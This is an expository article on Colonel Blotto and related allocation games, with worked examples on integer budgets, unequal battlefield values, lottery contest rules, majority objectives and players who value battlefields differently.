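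If the richer player can't divide its budget equally among the battlefields, a poorer player with an even number of units can gain a little. With 11 units against 8 on three battlefields, the poorer player gets 10/27, or about 0.370, compared with the 0.364 it would get if units were divisible. If the poorer player has an odd number of units, it must put an odd number on at least one battlefield, which helps the richer player.

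Requiring whole units also changes the steps on two battlefields. With 3 units against 2, the richer player can randomise between (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the poorer player between (2, 0) and (0, 2). The poorer player then gets 3/8 of the total, compared with 1/3 if units were divisible. *Discrete Colonel Blotto games with two battlefields* (2023) gives the equilibrium payoffs for every pair of budgets, including when only one player has to use whole units.

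No complete set of formulas exists yet for three or more battlefields. Hart solved the game for equal budgets and for budgets so close that both averages per battlefield fall between the same two whole numbers. Dziubiński solved many games with a larger gap, but not all the ones the paper's introduction lists as solved. Because of the condition on odd and even numbers, the b/2 formula doesn't cover games on three battlefields in which the richer player has 30 units and the poorer player has 18 to 29.

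Another of the paper's formulas, for when the poorer player's whole budget equals the richer player's average per battlefield (rounded down), is wrong in at least some cases. For 15 units against 5 on three battlefields, the proposed equilibrium has the richer player putting 5 on each battlefield and the poorer player putting all 5 on one, which gives the poorer player 1/6 of the total. But the richer player does better by allocating 6, 6 and 3 in random order. The poorer player then wins a battlefield only when its 5 units meet the 3, which happens one time in three, so its share falls to 1/9. The poorer player can't improve on that by dividing its units differently, so 1/9 is the equilibrium payoff.

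Dziubiński lists the general problem as open for budgets between these ranges, such as 6 or 7 units against 15 on three battlefields. No general formula is known, but a computer can find the payoffs for any particular pair of budgets by solving a linear program. The program's size grows roughly with the square of the richer player's budget divided by the number of battlefields.

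## What changes when some battlefields are worth more than others?

When the players agree on what each battlefield is worth, the poorer player can't earn more than the richer one, however the value is spread, because the copying argument applies to each battlefield separately. The spread can change the size of the richer player's lead. If no battlefield is worth too much, the lead is the same as with equal values. If one battlefield is worth more than all the others combined, a tiny budget advantage can be enough to win it.

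### The same payoffs in General Lotto

Suppose a richer player with 10 units and a poorer player with 8 compete over three battlefields worth 4, 4 and 2 points. In the General Lotto equilibrium, both players scale their allocations to the battlefields' values. If a battlefield holds a share v of the total value, the richer player draws an amount uniformly between 0 and 2v times its budget, which is 0 to 8 units on each large battlefield and 0 to 4 on the small one. The poorer player allocates nothing to any given battlefield with probability 1/5 and otherwise draws uniformly from the same range.

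Against the richer player's strategy, y units on a large battlefield win 4 points with probability y/8, and y units on the small one win 2 points with probability y/4. Each unit therefore earns half a point on average, up to 8 units on a large battlefield and 4 on the small one, so 8 units earn at most 4 of the 10 points on average. That is b/2 of the total, the same as with equal values. The richer player puts twice as many units, on average, on a battlefield worth twice as much, so winning it with the same probability takes twice as many units.

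### Making the amounts add up

As with equal values, these payoffs carry over to the Colonel Blotto game if each player can draw the amounts jointly without ever exceeding the budget. Their total equals the budget on average. Bichler and Ghosh point out that a total that never exceeds its average can never fall below it, so the amounts must add up to exactly the budget on every draw.

Mathematicians call random amounts "jointly mixable" if someone can draw them together so that their sum never varies. Three fair coins that each pay 0 or 1 are not jointly mixable. However the tosses depend on each other, a constant total would have to equal the average of 1.5, but the total is always a whole number.

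Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, show that for General Lotto amounts only one thing can go wrong. The top of the range on some battlefield may be more than the player's whole budget. If it isn't, a suitable way of drawing the amounts together always exists. For the poorer player, the top of the range is within the budget when

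v ≤ b/2

on every battlefield. The richer player only needs v to be at most 1/2, so the poorer player's condition decides the matter. With n equal battlefields it becomes b ≥ 2/n, as before.

In the example b/2 is 0.4, and the large battlefields are each worth exactly 0.4 of the total, so the condition just holds. The construction that Bichler and Ghosh give for the general case produces this strategy for the poorer player:

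- One time in five, leave the small battlefield empty and split the 8 units at a random point between the two large ones.
- Otherwise, draw an amount t between 0 and 4 for the small battlefield and pick one of the large battlefields at random. Half the time, put t there and 8 − 2t on the other large one. The rest of the time, put 8 − t there and nothing on the other.

Every draw uses exactly 8 units. Each battlefield gets no units with probability 1/5 and otherwise gets an amount drawn uniformly from its range. The poorer player therefore earns 4 points and the richer player 6.

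The richer player can use Gross and Wagner's hemisphere method on a triangle whose sides are the battlefield values 4, 4 and 2. With unequal sides, the player joins the projected point to the corners and divides the budget in proportion to the areas of the three smaller triangles. Three values can form a triangle only if the largest is less than half of their total.

If the most valuable battlefield is worth more than b/2 of the total but no more than half, the richer player can still use its General Lotto strategy, but the poorer player cannot use its own. The richer player's share is then at least 1 − b/2.

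### One battlefield worth more than the rest combined

Suppose the battlefields are worth 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of the total, and the richer player has 10 units against 9, so b is 0.9. The richer player can guarantee itself 0.6 by putting all 10 units on the first battlefield. In General Lotto, it would earn only 0.55. The poorer player sometimes puts as many as 12 units on that battlefield there, so the richer player can't be sure of winning it.

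When three battlefields are worth 6, 2 and 2, the first is worth more than the other two combined. Gross and Wagner show that players with equal budgets then both put everything on the most valuable battlefield. They tie on all three, so each gets half the total value. If one player has even a slightly larger budget, that player wins the most valuable battlefield outright, and their share rises from 0.5 to at least 0.6.

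The poorer player can keep the richer player's share close to 0.6. Suppose the poorer player has 9 units and the richer player has 10. One time in three, the poorer player leaves the large battlefield empty. Otherwise it puts a random amount there, with all amounts from 0 to 9 equally likely. It splits the rest evenly between the two small battlefields. Against this strategy, x units earn the richer player at most 0.2 + 0.4x/9 of the total value on the large battlefield and at most 0.4x/9 on a small one. The richer player's 10 units therefore earn at most 0.2 + 4/9, or about 0.644. The general limit is 0.2 + 0.4/b, where b is the poorer player's budget divided by the richer player's. With 100 units against 99, the richer player's equilibrium share is between 0.6 and about 0.604.

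If the richer player puts everything on the large battlefield and the poorer player uses this strategy, the poorer player wins two of the three battlefields but earns only 0.4, less than the richer player. With budgets of 100 and 99 units, this is almost an equilibrium, because the poorer player can't do better and the richer player could gain no more than about 0.004 by switching.

Unequal values can also shrink the richer player's lead. When the poorer player has half the richer player's budget and the three battlefields are worth the same, the poorer player earns 0.222 of the total. If the battlefields are instead worth 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the poorer player can ignore the smallest and play the two-battlefield equilibrium on the others. This earns at least a quarter of 0.98, or 0.245, so the richer player's share falls from 0.778 to at most 0.755.

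### Two unequal battlefields

For two battlefields, Gross and Wagner solved every case in 1950. Let v₁ be the share of the value on the more valuable battlefield, c the smaller value divided by the larger, and m the number 1/(1 − b) rounded down. The richer player's lead, which is its share minus the poorer player's, is

v₁(1 + cᵐ) / (1 + c + … + cᵐ⁻¹).

If the values are equal, c is 1 and the lead is 1/m, as before. The table gives the richer player's share for several budget ratios. At these ratios, the equal-values column also gives the General Lotto payoff.

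| Budget ratio b | Values 0.5 and 0.5 | Values 0.6 and 0.4 | Values 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 0.550 | 0.604 | 0.800 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.649 | 0.802 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.840 |

When the battlefields are unequal, a player gets most of the advantage of a larger budget by having slightly more than the opponent. With battlefields worth 0.8 and 0.2, a budget 1 per cent larger than the opponent's earns almost as much as one a third larger.

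When one player has 10 units, the other has 9, and two battlefields are worth 0.6 and 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which the poorer player puts a whole number of units from 0 to 9 on the more valuable battlefield and the rest on the other. Each number is two-thirds as likely as the one before, so the poorer player's most common choice is to put nothing on the more valuable battlefield. The richer player puts 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5 units there, with the largest amount most likely. The richer player wins the more valuable battlefield about 96 per cent of the time and the other about 7 per cent. On average it wins 1.03 battlefields, compared with 1.1 if the values were equal, but it earns 0.604 of the total value instead of 0.55.

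The equilibria in *Waging simple wars* (Macdonell and Mastronardi, 2015) can differ in how the players spread their units, but each player earns the same payoff in all of them.

### Three or more unequal battlefields

When budgets are equal, each player gets half of the total value by symmetry, so only the strategies remain to be found. *The Symmetric Blotto Game*, a RAND extension of Gross and Wagner's memorandum, already gave a method for constructing a solution in the general case.

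Games with unequal budgets proved harder to solve. *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, by Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, solves those in which the battlefields fall into groups of equal value. Each group must have at least three battlefields, and b, the smaller budget divided by the larger, must be more than 2 divided by the number of battlefields in the group. Each player divides the budget between the groups in proportion to their total value, without randomising, and then uses Roberson's solution for equal battlefields within each group.

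Suppose three battlefields are worth 3 points each and three others are worth 1 point each, and the budgets are 12 and 9 units. The richer player always puts 9 units on the first group and 3 on the second, and the poorer player puts 6.75 and 2.25. The budget ratio within each group is still 0.75, so the poorer player gets 0.375 of the total. Each player's split between the groups is predictable, but the opponent can't gain from knowing it, because a unit earns the same in either group.

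The condition that no battlefield is worth more than b/2 of the total covers all of these games and many more. Four battlefields worth 3, 3, 2 and 2 points don't form large enough groups for Schwartz and colleagues' result to apply. But with budgets of 12 and 9, b/2 is 0.375, and the largest battlefield is worth 0.3 of the total, so the poorer player again gets 0.375. There was no general method for games that fail the condition, such as the one with values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

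### An algorithm for any budgets and values

In November 2026, Bichler and Ghosh published an algorithm that handles any two budgets and any battlefield values, as long as both players share them. The user chooses a margin, such as 0.01, and the algorithm finds a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than that share of the total value by switching. Because the game is constant-sum, each player's payoff is also within that margin of their equilibrium payoff. The running time is polynomial in the length of the input and in one divided by the margin.

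The algorithm works on one player at a time and looks for a strategy that minimizes the most the opponent can earn in reply. This is difficult because both players have infinitely many allocations to choose from.

Bichler and Ghosh first show that a short list of amounts on each battlefield is enough. They take any nearly optimal strategy, sort the amounts it uses on a battlefield, and mark the ones that cut the draws into, say, a hundred equally likely parts. They then round every amount down to the nearest mark. The player stays within the budget because no amount goes up, and an opponent's chance of winning the battlefield with any given amount changes by only about one percentage point. Rounding may move an amount a long way if few draws fall nearby, but this does no harm because only the opponent's chance of winning matters.

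The best amounts to consider depend on a strategy that isn't known yet, so the algorithm uses a larger list of fractions that is certain to contain good substitutes. Once the player's possible amounts are listed, the opponent's only sensible responses to each are to match it or beat it by a tiny margin. If the matched and beaten amounts add up to less than the opponent's budget, the opponent can carry out the whole combination, because any spare amount, however small, covers all the tiny margins. If they add up to exactly the budget, the opponent can match them all but can't beat any.

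This leaves finitely many allocations, but far too many to list, so the algorithm improves the strategies over many rounds. In each round, it puts more weight on amounts that have been doing well on each battlefield and searches for a complete allocation that fits these weights and the budget. The final strategy picks at random from these allocations, so it always stays within the budget. If there are many low-value battlefields, the algorithm first replaces them with a smaller number of equal ones and later spreads the amounts back over the originals.

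### Why a fine grid can mislead

Dividing the budgets into very small units and solving the whole-unit game exactly would be simpler, but it can give the wrong answer however small the units are, as in Bichler and Ghosh's earlier example with two equal battlefields and a budget ratio of 2/3.

Suppose the richer player has 12 units, the poorer player has 8, and both must use whole units. The poorer player puts 0, 4 or 8 units on the first battlefield with equal probability. The richer player puts 3 or 8 units there with probability 1/3 each, and 5 or 9 with probability 1/6 each. Both put their remaining units on the second battlefield. This is an exact equilibrium, and the poorer player gets 1/3 of the total value.

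If the poorer player instead puts 3.5 units on the first battlefield and 4.5 on the second, the richer player wins both only when it has put more than 3.5 but less than 7.5 units on the first. The only amount in that range it uses is 5, which it chooses one time in six. Otherwise each player wins one battlefield, so the poorer player's share is half of 5/6, or 5/12, which is 1/12 more than before.

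The poorer player can't do this with whole units. If it puts 3 units on the first battlefield, it ties there whenever the richer player also puts 3 there. If it puts 4 on the first, it has 4 left for the second and ties there whenever the richer player puts 8 on the first. Each tie happens a third of the time, and only an amount between 3 and 4 on the first battlefield would avoid both.

Halving the units doesn't help. The half-unit grid has an equilibrium in which the richer player's amounts are 3.5, 4.5, 8 and 8.5, but the poorer player can gain 1/12 by putting 3.75 units on the first battlefield. The same happens on every finer grid, because the poorer player can always use an amount halfway between two neighbouring grid points.

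The payoff of 1/3 is correct in this case, since it is also the poorer player's equilibrium share when units are divisible. But the richer player's strategy is wrong and would earn 7/12 instead of 2/3 against an opponent who noticed the gap. Bichler and Ghosh's own algorithm avoids this error because it checks each strategy against every amount the opponent could use, including amounts between the listed ones.

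The algorithm depends on common values, because it can work out each player's strategy separately only if one player's gain is the other's loss. Otherwise, even games with two battlefields can be hard to solve. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) concerns games in which players allocate whole units, and the two payoffs from a battlefield need not add up to a fixed total and may change in several steps as the allocations change. Finding an accurate approximate equilibrium in such games is PPAD-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for finding equilibria in two-player games generally. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

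## What if spending more only raises the chance of winning a battlefield?

In the Lottery Blotto game, where a player's share of the spending on a battlefield is their chance of winning it, the richer player still earns more at equilibrium if both players value the battlefields alike, but by less than in the General Lotto game. With 12 units against 9, the richer player earns 12/21 of the total value, or about 0.571, compared with 0.625 in the General Lotto game.

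The lottery rule suits contests in which spending helps but doesn't settle the result. *Stochastic Asymmetric Blotto Games* (Duffy and Matros, 2017) uses the example of Florida in the 2012 presidential election. Barack Obama won the state even though his campaign and its allies spent $69.3 million there, against $81.3 million on Mitt Romney's side. Under the lottery rule, Obama's chance of winning would have been 46 per cent.

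### Spending in proportion to value

Friedman (1958) solved the game for two players in *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures*, a paper about how companies should divide their advertising among areas and media. At equilibrium, both players divide their budgets in proportion to the battlefields' values, without randomising. Each earns a share of the total value equal to their share of the combined budgets.

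Suppose three battlefields are worth 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of the total, and the budgets are 10 and 9 units. The richer player spends 6, 2 and 2 units, and the poorer player spends 5.4, 1.8 and 1.8. The richer player wins each battlefield with probability 10/19 and so earns about 0.526 of the total on average. In the Colonel Blotto game, the richer player could guarantee 0.6 by putting everything on the large battlefield. In this game, doing so would win the large battlefield only 65 per cent of the time and lose the other two, for an average share of 0.39.

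To see why neither player can do better, suppose a player has budget X and faces opponents whose budgets add up to S. If the opponents spend in proportion to value, a battlefield worth a share v of the total gets vS units from them. If the player puts vz units there, so that z is their spending per unit of value, they win it with probability

z/(z + S).

The player can vary z across battlefields, but its average, weighted by the battlefields' values, can't exceed X. Each increase in z adds less to the probability of winning than the one before, so moving spending from a battlefield with low z to one with high z loses more than it gains. The player therefore does best with the same z everywhere, which means spending in proportion to value and earning X/(X + S).

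This argument does not depend on the number of opponents. Duffy and Matros (2015) extend Friedman's result to any number of players and state that the equilibrium is unique. With budgets of 12, 9 and 4 units, the players earn 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16 of the total, so the richest player still earns the most, though less than half.

Robson (2005), in *Multi-Item Contests*, derives the two-player result from the value of an extra unit. If the richer player has x units on a battlefield worth v and the poorer player has y, an extra unit there is worth about

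vy/(x + y)² to the richer player and vx/(x + y)² to the poorer one.

At equilibrium, an extra unit must be worth the same to a player on every battlefield, or that player would move units around. Dividing one expression by the other shows that y/x must also be the same everywhere, so it equals the budget ratio b. Substituting y = bx into either expression shows that v/x is the same everywhere, so both players spend in proportion to value. This is the only equilibrium, because neither player can leave a battlefield empty in equilibrium. If one did, the other could win it with any positive amount and would always prefer to spend less there.

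Each player earns the same as in the simultaneous game if the battlefields come one after another and everyone sees each result before the next contest. *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games* (Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail, 2023) shows that it is still an equilibrium for all players to divide their remaining budgets in proportion to the values of the remaining battlefields. This rule depends on the players valuing each battlefield the same, and *A lottery Blotto game with heterogeneous items of asymmetric valuations* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2018) describes the two-player equilibria when they don't.

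### Why chance helps the poorer player

The poorer player's share is b/(1 + b) in the lottery game and b/2 in General Lotto. The table compares these shares with the poorer player's share in the Colonel Blotto game on three equal battlefields.

| Budget ratio b | Lottery Blotto | General Lotto | Colonel Blotto, three equal battlefields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.474 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.429 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
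| 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.050 | 0 |

A player with half the richer player's budget earns a third of the total in the lottery game and a quarter in General Lotto. As b gets smaller, the poorer player's lottery share approaches twice their General Lotto share.

The difference arises because the poorer player leaves some battlefields empty in General Lotto, and the richer player wins those unopposed. In the lottery game, spending a little on a battlefield still gives a small chance of winning it, so the poorer player competes on every battlefield.

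Each unit therefore earns the same, whoever spends it. With budgets of 12 and 9, every unit in the lottery game earns an average of 1/21 of the total value, or about 4.8 per cent. In General Lotto, the richer player's units earn about 5.2 per cent each and the poorer player's about 4.2 per cent. Kovenock and Roberson describe competition under the lottery rule as softer.

Robson also considers rules that raise each player's spending to a power r before comparing them, so that x units win against y with probability

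xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ).

The lottery game has r = 1. If every battlefield has the same r, and r is at most 1, both players still spend on each battlefield in proportion to its value. The poorer player then earns bʳ/(1 + bʳ), where b is the poorer player's budget divided by the richer player's. When b is 1/2, the poorer player earns 0.414 if r is 1/2 and 0.333 if r is 1. Robson shows that raising r on any battlefield helps the richer player.

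When r is larger than 1, proportional spending may no longer be an equilibrium. Suppose r is 2 and the players have 12 and 6 units on three equal battlefields. If both divide their units equally, the poorer player wins each battlefield with probability 4/20, or 0.6 battlefields on average. Spending 3, 3 and 0 would raise that average to 0.72. But if the poorer player always leaves the same battlefield empty, the richer player will move nearly all their units away from it, and the poorer player can win it with few units. No pair of fixed divisions is stable, just as when the higher allocation always wins. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024), an equilibrium without randomising also isn't guaranteed when r can differ between battlefields.

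### The average and the single play

A share of two-thirds is an average, and the richer player can still lose a particular play. Suppose the players have 2 units and 1 unit on three equal battlefields. The poorer player wins each battlefield with probability 1/3. If the three lotteries are independent, the poorer player wins

- no battlefields in 8 of 27 plays
- one battlefield in 12 of 27
- two battlefields in 6 of 27
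- all three in 1 of 27.

So the poorer player takes most of the value in 7 of 27 plays, or about 26 per cent of the time, even though neither player has made a mistake. On average, the poorer player wins one battlefield and the richer player wins two.

Robson assumes independent lotteries in proving that a player's expected payoff is the sum of each battlefield's value times the chance of winning it, but the formula holds without that assumption. If a single draw decided all three battlefields, the poorer player would win all of them a third of the time and none otherwise. They would still win one battlefield on average, but they would win a majority in 9 of 27 plays, instead of 7 with independent lotteries.

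### Playing for a majority

Now suppose each player wants only to win a majority of the total value. With 2 units against 1 on three equal battlefields, both players again divide their budgets equally at equilibrium. The richer player wins a majority with probability 20/27 (about 0.741), which is higher than their two-thirds share of the total payoff.

A majority objective increases the richer player's advantage because the poorer player has to win two lotteries with the odds against them, and winning only one earns nothing. With nine equal battlefields, the richer player's chance of winning a majority rises to 0.855. Kovenock and Roberson explain that adding battlefields reduces the noise in the overall contest because each battlefield is an independent lottery. With 101 equal battlefields, a player with 12 units against 9 wins a majority about 93 per cent of the time, but earns only 0.571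 of the total value on average.

Fighting the battles in sequence doesn't change these chances. Klumpp and Konrad (2018), in *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, study equal battlefields contested one at a time until one player has a majority. At equilibrium, each player puts the same amount into every battle, whatever the score. A player who has lost the first battle doesn't put more into the second, because they also need units for the third. With 2 units against 1 and three battles, the richer player still wins with probability 20/27.

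### Pivotal battlefields

When the battlefields have different values, playing for a majority also changes how players divide their budgets. In a laboratory experiment, Duffy and Matros gave two players 120 tokens each and four battlefields worth 35, 30, 25 and 10 points. Players who want the highest total should spend 42, 36, 30 and 12 tokens on them, in that order. Players who want a majority should spend 40 on each of the three larger battlefields and nothing on the smallest. Any two of the larger ones are worth more than 50 points, so the smallest never affects who wins the majority.

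A battlefield is pivotal if, given the results on all the others, whoever wins it gets the majority. A battlefield's Banzhaf power index is the number of combinations of results on the other battlefields that make it pivotal, divided by the sum of these numbers for all the battlefields. Banzhaf proposed the index for weighted voting in 1965. In the example, it is 1/3 for each of the larger battlefields and zero for the smallest. Lake showed in 1979 that when the budgets are equal, both players should divide them in proportion to this index.

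The same reasoning about extra units explains why. An extra unit matters only if the battlefield is pivotal, so the probability that it is pivotal replaces the battlefield's value in Robson's expressions. This probability is the same for both players, so at equilibrium they divide their budgets in the same proportions. The richer player therefore again wins each contested battlefield with probability equal to their share of the combined budgets.

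If the budgets are equal, every combination of results is equally likely, so counting them is enough. If the budgets are unequal, combinations in which the richer player wins many battlefields are more likely. Duffy and Matros show that this makes no difference with up to four battlefields, but it can with five.

Their example has one battlefield worth 3 points and four worth 1 point each. To win a majority, a player needs the large battlefield and at least one small one, or all four small ones. The large battlefield is pivotal unless one player wins all four small ones. A small battlefield is pivotal only if one player wins the large battlefield and the other player wins the remaining three small ones.

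With equal budgets, the large battlefield decides the contest with probability 7/8, and each small one does with probability 1/8. Both players put 7/11 of their budgets (about 0.636) on the large battlefield and 1/11 on each small one. If one player has twice the other's budget, the probabilities are 64/81 and 10/81, and the fraction for the large battlefield falls to 8/13 (about 0.615), because the richer player is now more likely to win all four small battlefields, in which case the large one doesn't matter. Players who wanted the highest total would put only 3/7 of their budgets (about 0.429) on the large battlefield.

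In this game, the richer player wins the majority with probability 176/243, or about 0.724. This is slightly less than the probability of 0.741 with three equal battlefields, because the result now depends more heavily on a single lottery.

This calculation gives the equilibrium if one exists. Duffy and Matros proved that one exists for three battlefields if neither budget is more than three times the other, and for four if the smaller budget is at least 9/11 of the larger. Budgets of 12 and 9 units don't meet the condition for four battlefields. Kim and Kim later proved that the game has exactly one equilibrium for any number of battlefields (*Existence of a unique Nash equilibrium for an asymmetric lottery Blotto game*, 2019). Majority games in which the higher allocation always wins have no such guarantee, as Young's lobbyist example shows.

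## Can the poorer player end up ahead when the two value the battlefields differently?

Yes, this can happen even in a Lottery Blotto game with two battlefields. The richer player has a budget of 1 and values the battlefields at 0.9 and 0.1. The poorer player has a budget of about 0.894 and values them at 0.5 each. At equilibrium, the richer player earns 0.574 of its own total value and the poorer player earns 0.613 of its own.

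### What it means to be ahead

Doubling the richer player's values to 1.8 and 0.2 would not change how either player spends in equilibrium, but it would reverse the ranking. The richer player would earn 1.148 points and the poorer player 0.613.

Raw points can also make the poorer player look better off than it is. In an example from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, the poorer player values two battlefields at 1 and 5, and an opponent with twice the budget values them at 1 and 0.5. At equilibrium, the poorer player earns 2.161 of a possible 6 points, a share of 0.360, and the richer player earns 1.223 of a possible 1.5, a share of 0.815.

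Comparing shares removes the effect of scale, but dividing by the total is a convention, since the game does not specify that winning everything matters equally to both players. Dividing each player's payoff by the value of that player's most valuable battlefield also removes the effect of scale, and it can rank the players differently. If the poorer player in the opening example has a budget of 0.75, the shares are 0.629 for the richer player and 0.566 for the poorer, so the richer player is ahead. Divided by the value of each player's most valuable battlefield, the payoffs are 0.70 for the richer player and 1.13 for the poorer, so the poorer player is ahead.

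The argument for using shares is that players with equal chances of winning get equal payoffs. If a fair coin decided every battlefield, each player's expected share would be one half, whatever their values. Under the other convention, the richer player would get 0.56 on average and the poorer player 1, so the poorer player would be ahead only because it spreads its value more evenly.

We can't tell from the shares which player is more satisfied with the result. If the values are sums of money, such as the profits two companies expect from the same markets, we can compare the raw totals directly. A company that wins 0.574 of a possible 10 million earns more than one that wins 0.613 of a possible 5 million.

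### Finding the equilibrium

Let v be a battlefield's value to the richer player and w its value to the poorer player, and let x and y be what they spend there. With separate values, Robson's expressions for the worth of a small extra amount of spending, per unit, become

vy/(x + y)² for the richer player and wx/(x + y)² for the poorer one.

As with common values, both players spend something on every battlefield at equilibrium, and an extra unit is worth the same to a player on each. Dividing the poorer player's expression by the richer player's shows that wx/(vy) is also the same on both battlefields. Call this number c. Then

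x/y = c · v/w,

which is 1.8c on the first battlefield and 0.2c on the second. Whatever the budgets, the richer player's spending relative to the poorer player's is nine times as high on the first battlefield as on the second.

Substituting this into the richer player's expression shows that the spending on each battlefield is in proportion to

v²w/(w + cv)² for the richer player and vw²/(w + cv)² for the poorer one.

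Only c is still unknown, and the budgets determine it. The first rule says that the richer player spends c · v/w times as much as the poorer player on each battlefield. Adding up both players' spending gives the budget ratio b, the poorer player's budget divided by the richer player's:

b = (1 + 0.72c + 0.36c²) / (1.64c + 0.72c² + 0.1296c³).

The right-hand side falls steadily as c rises, so each budget ratio corresponds to exactly one value of c. This game therefore has exactly one equilibrium for every pair of budgets. When c is 10/11, b is about 0.894, and the equilibrium is as follows.

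| | First battlefield | Second battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the richer player | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value to the poorer player | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Richer player's spending | 0.942 | 0.058 |
| Poorer player's spending | 0.576 | 0.318 |
| Richer player's chance of winning | 0.621 | 0.154 |
| Poorer player's chance of winning | 0.379 | 0.846 |

The richer player earns 0.9 × 0.621 + 0.1 × 0.154, or about 0.574. The poorer player earns 0.5 × 0.379 + 0.5 × 0.846, or about 0.613.

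Equal returns on both battlefields mark a player's best allocation here, not its worst, because each extra unit on a battlefield adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. For the richer player, the return falls at a rate of 2vy/(x + y)³, which is positive wherever the poorer player spends anything. At the equilibrium, an extra unit is worth about 0.225 to the richer player on either battlefield. If that player moves spending from one to the other, the units taken away were worth more than 0.225 each and the units added are worth less, so the player loses. The same is true for the poorer player, whose extra unit is worth about 0.204.

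We can check the poorer player's allocation with a formula from Kovenock and Arjona (2019), *A full characterization of best-response functions in the lottery Colonel Blotto game*. If a player's best reply covers every battlefield, the two players' combined spending on each one is proportional to the square root of the product of the replying player's value for it and the opponent's spending there. For the poorer player, these square roots are √(0.5 × 0.942) = 0.686 and √(0.5 × 0.058) = 0.170. Dividing the combined budgets of 1.894 in that proportion gives 1.518 and 0.376. Subtracting the richer player's spending of 0.942 and 0.058 leaves 0.576 and 0.318, as in the table.

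### Why the poorer player does so well

The richer player cares mostly about the first battlefield and spends 94 per cent of its budget there. That leaves the second battlefield, which accounts for half of the total value to the poorer player, almost undefended.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* compares building a best reply to filling a vessel with water. The player spends first on the battlefield with the highest return, until the return there falls to that of the next-best battlefield, and then spends on both. For the poorer player, the first units are worth about 16 times as much on the second battlefield as on the first. It therefore puts 0.176, about a fifth of its budget, on the second battlefield before spending anything on the first, which already gives it a three in four chance of winning the second. The remaining 0.718 is split between the two, with most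 going to the first, because the chance of winning the second can't rise much further.

The poorer player gets 69 per cent of its payoff from the second battlefield, where it spends only 36 per cent of its budget.

Suppose instead that both players had the same values. With these budgets, the richer player would then win each battlefield 52.8 per cent of the time and the poorer player 47.2 per cent. The difference in values changes these chances in both players' favour:

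- On the first battlefield, the richer player's chance of winning rises by 9.3 percentage points. This is worth 0.083 to the richer player and costs the poorer player 0.046.
- On the second battlefield, the poorer player's chance rises by 37.4 points. This is worth 0.187 to the poorer player and costs the richer player 0.037.

Both players gain overall from the difference in values, the richer by about 0.046 and the poorer by about 0.141. The larger budget alone would have put the richer player ahead by 0.056, but the poorer player gains 0.095 more, so it finishes ahead by 0.039.

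The two players' values matter more here than a budget difference of about 11 per cent. If the players swap budgets but keep their values, the one who values the battlefields equally has the larger budget and earns 0.666, while the other earns 0.506.

### The budget at which the lead changes

The table shows the payoffs in the same game for several budget ratios. The first row has equal budgets, so neither player is richer.

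| Budget ratio b | Player with values 0.9 and 0.1 | Player with values 0.5 and 0.5 | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.640 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.572 | 0.614 | 0.90 |
| 0.835 | 0.595 | 0.595 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.629 | 0.566 | 1.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.755 | 0.441 | 2.28 |

The poorer player is ahead if its budget is more than 325/389 (about 0.835) of the richer player's, and behind if it is less. With common values, the poorer player would always be behind.

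The players are level exactly when c is 1, and this is true in any lottery game between two players whose values each add up to one. Using the rule for x/y, the richer player wins a battlefield with probability cv/(w + cv) and the poorer player with probability w/(w + cv). The richer player's lead is therefore the sum, over all the battlefields, of

(cv² − w²)/(w + cv).

If c is 1, each term is v − w, and the terms add up to zero because both players' values have the same total. Each term grows as c grows, so the richer player is ahead when c is above 1 and behind when c is below 1.

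Since c is the worth of an extra unit to the poorer player divided by its worth to the richer player, the leader is always the player who would gain less from an extra unit. With common values, c equals the richer player's budget divided by the poorer player's, so the richer player leads. In the worked example, the poorer player leads and would gain at a rate of 0.204 per extra unit, compared with 0.225 for the richer player.

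Setting c to 1 also gives the break-even budget ratio, which is the sum of vw²/(v + w)² over the battlefields divided by the sum of v²w/(v + w)². In the example, these sums are about 0.184 and 0.221.

### How far the reversal can go

The break-even ratio falls as the richer player cares less about the second battlefield. Suppose the richer player values the first battlefield at almost 1 and the second at almost nothing, while the poorer player still values them equally. The richer player then puts nearly everything on the first battlefield, so the poorer player can win the second with very little of its budget and use the rest to compete for the first. With budgets of 1 and 0.6, the richer player earns about 0.625 and the poorer player about 0.688. The break-even ratio in this case is close to one half.

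The break-even ratio of the poorer player's budget to the richer player's falls further if the poorer player cares more about the battlefield that the richer player neglects. It is close to 1 − q when the poorer player values that battlefield at q. With q at 0.9 and a budget only a fifth of the richer player's, the poorer player earns about 0.917 and the richer player about 0.833. So no fixed budget advantage, however large, guarantees that the richer player earns more for all possible valuations.

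Yet the players' values can differ greatly without helping the poorer player. Suppose Red values three battlefields at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and Blue values them at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. These values are mirror images, so the two sums in the break-even formula are equal, the break-even ratio is 1, and Red is ahead whenever Red has the larger budget. With 12 units against 9, Red earns 0.898 and Blue earns 0.526. The values in the worked example favour the poorer player because they lack this symmetry. There, the richer player's value lies almost entirely on a battlefield that the poorer player also wants, while half of the poorer player's value lies where the richer player has little reason to compete.

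### What a budget still guarantees

In any equilibrium of the lottery game, the richer player still gets more than half of its own total value. More generally, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* proves that each player's equilibrium share of its own total value is at least as large as its share of the combined budgets, whatever the two players' values are.

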